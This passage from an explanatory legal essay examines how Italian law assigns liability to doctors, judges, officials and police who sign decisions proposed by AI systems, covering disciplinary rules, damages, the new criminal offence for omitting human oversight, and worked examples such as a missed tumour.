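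The statute makes an exception for acts that a ministerial decree classifies as automated or "substantially automated". Taxpayers have no right under Article 6-bis to comment on a draft of these acts, so officials hear least from taxpayers about the most automated decisions. The exception makes some sense for arithmetic. If a taxpayer declared 1,000 euros of tax and paid 900, discussing it beforehand would rarely change the result.

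A notice from an automated check of a tax return may carry the name of an official who has never seen it. Since 1993, Italian law has allowed offices to replace the handwritten signature on computer-produced documents with the printed name of the official responsible. The taxpayer can report an error after the notice arrives, but a person may not look at the case until she does. These checks are among the most automated acts in Italian administration, but the new provision in Article 14 of Law 132 probably doesn't cover them because they follow fixed rules.

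#### Refusals by INPS

A person who applies to a town for help with rent has a protection similar to the hairdresser's. Under Article 10-bis of Law 241, an office must normally give its reasons before it refuses an application and allow ten days for comments. The woman whose application was checked by software that counted her brother's loan as earnings could send the loan agreement before the official signed.

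Article 10-bis does not apply to social security and welfare claims that institutes such as INPS handle. If INPS used the same software for one of its own benefits, the official might have only the file and the program's proposal to go on. He would have full authority to reject the proposal but might see no reason to. The woman could explain the loan only in an appeal.

INPS and the revenue agency do not appear to publish figures on how often officials overrule these systems. For VeRa, the agency could start by counting how many listed taxpayers its officials clear before an assessment, and how many they clear only after receiving comments. If many are cleared only after comments, that would suggest officials need the taxpayer's information to spot the program's mistakes. INPS could invite comments from a random sample of applicants before refusing them a benefit, and count how many of the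 planned refusals its officials then drop.

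## Who answers when a person only signs what the machine produced

An INPS official who signs a wrong refusal because a program proposed it may never face personal consequences. Articles 7, 14 and 15 of Law 132 identify the person who decides. But the consequences for that person depend mainly on older liability laws, which often require gross negligence, and on a decree that took effect on 30 September 2026.

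### Doctors between two risks

Under Law 24 of 2017, known as the Gelli-Bianco law, an injured patient can sue the hospital, the doctor or both. The hospital is liable for breach of contract, even when its doctor was at fault, and the patient normally has ten years to claim. A hospital doctor who has no contract with the patient is liable only in tort, so the patient has to prove that the doctor was at fault and normally has five years to claim.

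If both are liable, the patient can collect the full sum from either. Diritto.it's *Responsabilità sanitaria* reports an April 2026 order of the Court of Cassation about a miscarriage after an amniocentesis, in which the doctor was liable for the whole loss even though the lower court had put his contribution at 50 per cent. Likewise, a patient harmed by both a program's mistake and a doctor's could sue the doctor without first working out their shares.

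The hospital can recover what it paid from the doctor only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Some private clinics tried to avoid this limit by making doctors promise to reimburse everything. According to QuiFinanza's *Errore medico, quali sono i diritti del paziente e come tutelarli*, the Court of Cassation refused to enforce such a promise in judgment 9949 of 2026. So when a doctor makes an ordinary mistake with an AI tool, the clinic normally bears the cost.

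Article 590-sexies of the criminal code protects a doctor who harms a patient through lack of skill if she followed an official guideline that suited the case. A program's answer is not an official guideline. A doctor who follows a guideline found by Mia, the national platform for family doctors, is protected only if it suits the patient, so a guideline for children would not protect her if the patient is 70. A temporary rule also limits criminal liability to gross negligence where there is a serious staff shortage. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Medici, prorogato lo scudo penale. In Parlamento si prepara la riforma* (2026) reports that the government extended this rule to 31 December 2026 while Parliament considers a wider reform.

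A doctor who follows wrong advice from a program can't defend herself by blaming it, since Article 7(5) leaves the decision to her. A court will ask what a careful colleague would have done with the same patient and information. If the program's mistake was hard to spot, she may be only slightly at fault, or not at all.

A radiologist who rejects correct advice faces a different risk, because the program may have recorded the warning she dismissed. Suppose software flags 1,000 scans, of which 60 show cancer. She dismisses 800 of the warnings and orders more tests for the other 200 patients, which reveal 58 cancers. Only two of her 800 dismissals were wrong. But if one of those two cases reaches court, the court will see a dated warning in the file and no sign of the 798 women she spared an unnecessary test.

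The radiologist is legally safest ordering tests whenever the software raises an alarm. When it raises none, she can still order a test without much legal risk, but nothing in the file will prompt her to. Liability thus gives her a stronger reason to obey alarms than to look for what the software missed. Writing a short reason each time she dismisses an alarm would reduce the pressure to obey, because a court could then judge her reasoning at the time instead of the outcome.

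### Magistrates: discipline and damages

Legislative Decree 109 of 2006 lists the disciplinary offences of ordinary magistrates, and the CSM cannot punish conduct outside the list. Sanlorenzo (2026), in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that a breach of professional ethics is therefore not automatically an offence, and neither is a breach of the CSM's recommendations on AI. Her view carries some weight because she is an advocate general in the prosecutor general's office at the Court of Cassation, which brings disciplinary charges. She identifies several listed offences that misuse of AI could meet:

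- improperly entrusting one's own duties to "others";
- issuing a measure with no reasons, or with reasons that are only apparent;
- seriously breaching the law through ignorance or inexcusable negligence;
- seriously or repeatedly disregarding rules or directives on the judicial service and its IT systems;
- behaving seriously improperly towards the parties, for example by entering their personal data in an AI tool.

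No disciplinary ruling has decided whether "others" includes a machine. Sanlorenzo thinks it does. The CSM's disciplinary section has already punished judges who let an assistant prepare a measure and then failed to check it, and a judge who does the same with a chatbot has neglected the same duty. The accused judge could reply that "others" ordinarily means other people, and that interpretation should not add to a closed list of offences.

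The case law on copied judgments may be easier to apply. Disciplinary judges accept copying, especially in descriptive passages, if the text shows an independent decision. If the judge merely transcribed someone else's reasons, they treat the judgment as having reasons in appearance only. But this test can fail too, because a chatbot can simulate reasoning.

Article 15(1) of Law 132 may matter most for the offence of seriously breaching the law, because it provides a rule to breach that explicitly mentions AI. Sanlorenzo thinks a breach of the article can have disciplinary relevance by itself. But given the closed list she describes, it is safer to assume that a prosecutor would still have to show that the breach was serious and the negligence inexcusable.

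She also considers it improper for a judge to leave AI-drafted reasons unchecked, even after the court has announced the result. The Cagliari court's refusal to overturn the Oristano judgment would not rule out a disciplinary charge, because the Court of Cassation held in judgment 29201 of 2025 that the outcome of an appeal doesn't settle whether the judge committed an offence.

Disciplinary penalties range from a warning to removal and affect only the magistrate's employment, so they don't compensate the losing party. A party who wants compensation has to claim against the state under Law 117 of 1988, normally after using up the ordinary appeals. The claim requires intent, a denial of justice or gross negligence. Since a reform in 2015, gross negligence has included a manifest breach of the law, misreading the facts or the evidence, and asserting a fact that the file indisputably rules out.

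Facts made up by an AI tool fit this definition well. In the leaking roof case, the judge's program might write that the owner never complained, although his registered letter is in the file. If the judge signs that sentence, she has denied a fact that the file establishes. But if the program gives more weight to the builder's expert, and she signs without opening the owner's expert report, the owner would probably get no compensation. Law 117 normally excludes liability for how a judge assesses evidence, even though here she would have delegated a decision that Article 15(1) reserves to her.

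He could argue that she manifestly breached Article 15 itself. The court would then consider how clear and precise the article is, and his argument would be weaker because the article does not define "decision". He would also have to show that a judge who had read both reports would have decided differently.

If the state pays for a breach or misreading caused by the judge's inexcusable negligence, it must seek reimbursement from her. It can recover at most half a year's net salary unless she acted intentionally. Unlike Decree 109, Law 117 also covers administrative and tax judges.

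### Officials and the phrase "only one responsible"

Under Article 28 of the Constitution, public employees are directly liable for acts that violate people's rights, and their civil liability extends to the state or public body they work for. Law 132 is an ordinary statute, so its Article 14(2), which makes the person who decides the only one responsible, can't remove that guarantee. A woman whose town wrongly refused her help with rent can still challenge the refusal and claim damages from the town. She would usually prefer to sue the town, since it has the money to pay.

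The phrase does not protect the supplier either. The town can sue the company under their contract if the program doesn't do what the company promised. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. But it covers injuries and property damage, not the loss of a benefit.

The phrase has more effect inside the administration, where it prevents an official from excusing a bad decision by pointing to the program. The manager who set a target of sixty signatures an afternoon may try to use the same words to avoid blame. This is hard to defend, because setting the target was a separate decision and she should be liable for her own fault.

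When an official's decision costs public money, the Court of Auditors (*Corte dei conti*) can order her to repay part of it if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The Foti law of January 2026 defined gross negligence for this purpose much as Law 117 does, and the definition includes denying a fact that the file plainly establishes. Unless she acted intentionally or enriched herself, she pays at most 30 per cent of the loss and at most twice her annual gross pay.

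Suppose a program approves 40 applicants whose documents show they earn too much, and the town pays them 150,000 euros in total. The official who signed the approvals without opening the files earns 30,000 euros a year. She would pay at most 45,000 euros, which is 30 per cent of the loss, because that is less than twice her annual pay.

A wrongful refusal usually saves the town money, so the Court of Auditors has nothing to recover unless the applicant sues and wins. This kind of liability therefore gives an official a reason to check the program's approvals but hardly any reason to check its refusals, where applicants most need a careful human decision.

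Quotidiano Sanità's *L'atto medico tra disciplina di settore e riforma del danno erariale* (2026) describes a similar shift for doctors in public hospitals. The Foti law reduces what doctors risk paying for gross negligence and leaves the health authorities with a growing share of the cost of medical harm.

### What Decree 160 added

Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 carries out part of the task that Law 132 gave the government. The proposed EU directive on AI liability could have covered some of the same issues, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, according to Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili*. The decree's final text, summarised in Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), adds a new offence to the criminal code, Article 437-bis, which covers only high-risk AI systems and only conduct that endangers life, people's safety or the security of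 the state.

| Conduct | Whom it reaches | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out safety or human oversight measures in design, training, production or marketing | People who develop, make or sell the system | Intent or gross negligence |
| Altering a system | Anyone who does so | Intent |
| Leaving out human oversight while using a system | Professional users | Intent |

A developer who intentionally leaves out the measures faces one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the omission endangers the security of the state. For gross negligence, the penalty falls by a sixth to a third, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026). These penalties can apply even if no harm occurs. In an example from Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a system that controls traffic lights can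 create the necessary danger without causing an accident.

The government narrowed the offence for professional users. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, shows that the June draft treated users like developers and would have punished both for gross negligence. In the final text, a user commits the offence only by intentionally omitting oversight. A radiologist who reads too quickly, or an official who signs refusals in a hurry, has probably not done that.

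Someone other than the person who signs may be the most exposed to prosecution. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* equates the professional user with the AI Act's deployer, which is usually the organisation. A hospital director who knowingly let software clear scans unsupervised would fit the offence better than a doctor who worked badly. The offence doesn't cover most court judgments and benefit refusals because they don't endanger anyone's life or safety.

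Even for hospitals, the summaries leave it unclear which errors count. Mondaq says a user must endanger life or public or individual safety, while Cyber Security 360 omits "individual". A missed tumour would count under either wording because it threatens a life, but a missed wrist fracture would count only under Mondaq's.

Timing is a greater obstacle to prosecution. Until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, a defendant can argue that no European rule required the measure she left out. Criminal courts have to interpret offences strictly, so this argument has a good chance of succeeding.

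Companies can also face fines of roughly 155,000 to 1.55 million euros, and a ban on contracts with public authorities, if someone commits the offence in their interest, for example to save money on checks. Rinaldini points out that a company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender, which matters when several teams configured and supervised a system. But the law on corporate offences excludes the state, local authorities and other non-commercial public bodies, so it covers a private clinic or a software company but not a ministry, a court or a town hall.

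#### Police decisions

The decree regulates police decisions more closely than Law 132 regulates those of doctors, judges and officials. When police use AI output in a measure that affects a person's legal position, Article 3 requires a qualified human to review it and document the review. Article 10 prohibits basing any decision with adverse legal effects on facial recognition alone, and requires logs to be kept for five years. A 2018 Italian decree implementing the EU directive on police data had already banned harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorised them.

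The documented review is the more useful addition because a suspect's lawyer can ask who compared the faces, when and with what result. An empty record would be evidence that nobody compared them. The lawyer in the leaking roof case has no similar record to request.

#### Claims for damages

The decree's civil rules help people who claim that an AI system harmed them. Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026) lists the main ones:

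- A claimant can ask the court to order disclosure of technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court can take this into account when it decides what happened.
- If the harm arises from a breach of an AI Act duty, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise.
- Compliance with the AI Act, even if certified, does not automatically exclude liability.
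- The claimant can sue the defendant's insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy.

These rules can reach both makers and users of AI systems, but the presumption requires a breach of the AI Act. A hospital that breaches only Article 7 of Law 132, for instance by not telling a patient about its software, does not trigger it. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the presumption also has little to apply to in hospitals, courts and benefit offices for now.

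#### A later decree with a stronger rule

Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October, according to In Terris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026). It covers the supervisory authorities and training, including courses for magistrates, officials and health workers. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* reports that Article 41 of the decree also reserves certain employers' decisions to humans. Hiring, promotion, discipline and evaluation require an "effective and autonomous" human decision, and a dismissal based purely on automated processing is void, even if the worker consented.

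The government thus gave the rule on employment decisions the sanction that Parliament left out of Articles 7, 14 and 15. A dismissed worker still has to show that the manager who signed the letter did not really decide. If the worker succeeds, the consequence is certain, whereas a litigant who proves the same about a judge must still persuade the appeal court that it has any legal consequence.

### A tumour that both the software and the doctor missed

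A 54-year-old woman has a mammogram at a public hospital in November 2026. The software gives it a low risk score, and the radiologist, who sees the score before reading the image, finds nothing. Eleven months later another doctor diagnoses breast cancer, and the tumour is faintly visible on the old image.

The woman can claim against the hospital, the radiologist or both, but must first attempt mediation or ask for a court-appointed expert assessment. The main question is whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour in November. An expert who knows where to look will find it easily, so a fairer test would mix the image with 50 others and show them to ten radiologists without the score. The first reading was probably negligent if nine of them notice the tumour, but probably not if only three do.

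Both sides can cite the software's mistake. The radiologist can argue that the tumour must have been hard to see if even the software missed it. The patient can reply that the low score made the radiologist look less carefully, as the British readers did when AI failed to mark a cancer.

The patient may do better to challenge how the hospital organised the work. The hospital chose to show radiologists the score before they read the images, and decided how many images each of them had to read. Under Decree 160 she can ask the court to order disclosure of the documents on human oversight, which might show that the radiologist had 40 seconds for each mammogram. She can't rely on the presumption of causation for a breach of the AI Act's device duties, because those duties did not apply in November 2026. She therefore has to prove what harm the eleven-month delay caused her, such as a larger operation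 or a lower chance of survival.

Suppose the court awards the claimant 200,000 euros and the hospital pays. If the radiologist was slightly negligent, she reimburses nothing. If she was grossly negligent and earns 90,000 euros a year, the Foti law limits her share to 60,000 euros, leaving the hospital or its insurer to cover at least 140,000.

A criminal case for negligent injury is possible, but Article 437-bis would hardly apply to the radiologist, because she did look at the image. The manufacturer might also pay nothing, because one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. Software that finds 90 per cent of cancers misses the other 10 per cent even when it works as intended. The patient would have a better case against the manufacturer if the software had performed much worse on the hospital's type of X-ray machine and the company had given no warning.

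Article 7(5) does not change the radiologist's liability. She took the decision, as the article requires, and would have been liable for a negligent reading even without the article.

### Whether the blame falls on the right person

The hospital and the manufacturer chose the software, its settings and the number of images on the radiologist's list, yet a lawsuit would begin with what she failed to see. Critics object that a rule reserving the decision to a human places the blame on the person with the least control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Article 14(2) is the most open to this objection, because it makes an official with no say over the program the only one responsible.

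In Italy, the objection is weaker than it first appears when it comes to compensation. Hospitals, public bodies and the state pay most of it, and the law limits their ability to recover it from the individual. But a doctor can still spend two years as a suspect, and a judge can still face a disciplinary trial. These rules also don't ensure that anyone examines the choices that made the mistake likely.

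Defenders of personal liability reply that without it people would have even less reason to check a program that is nearly always right. This argument is persuasive where checking is quick and a failure to check is easy to prove. A lawyer can look up a precedent in five minutes, and a court that finds the precedent doesn't exist can penalise the lawyer that same day for not checking.

An official with a pile of applications has a much weaker incentive to check. Suppose the program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a proper check takes ten minutes, and one missed error in 2,000 ends with the official paying 20,000 euros. Skipping a check costs her, on average, 50 cents (0.05 × 1/2,000 × 20,000). Few people would do ten minutes' work and explain the growing backlog to a superior to save 50 cents. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise the figure to only five euros, but it could frighten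 her into refusing every doubtful applicant. Italians call this *paura della firma*, "fear of signing", and supporters of the Foti law cited it as a reason to limit liability.

Law 132 contains a better principle than either side's. As Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) explains, Article 24 required the government to make criminal liability depend on a person's actual level of control over the system. Decree 160 does this in part by making developers liable for gross negligence and users only for intentional omissions. However, doctors are still subject to the ordinary offences of negligent injury and manslaughter, and officials to the jurisdiction of the Court of Auditors.

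Courts could apply the same idea when they assess negligence. An official who could open the file, had time to read it and signed anyway should answer for the mistake. If the software hid the documents, or her manager allowed four minutes for each case, more of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way. To tell these situations apart, a court needs to know what she could see and how long she had, which a disclosure order can reveal only if the office recorded it.
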